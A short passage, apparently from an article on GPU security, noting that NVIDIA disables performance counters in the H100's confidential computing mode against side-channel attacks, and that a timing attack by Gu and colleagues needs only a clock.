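Restricting access to performance counters is easier. NVIDIA disables them in the H100's confidential computing mode to prevent their use in side-channel attacks. This blocks the profiler that Gu and colleagues used to first notice the barriers, but their attack itself needs only a clock.
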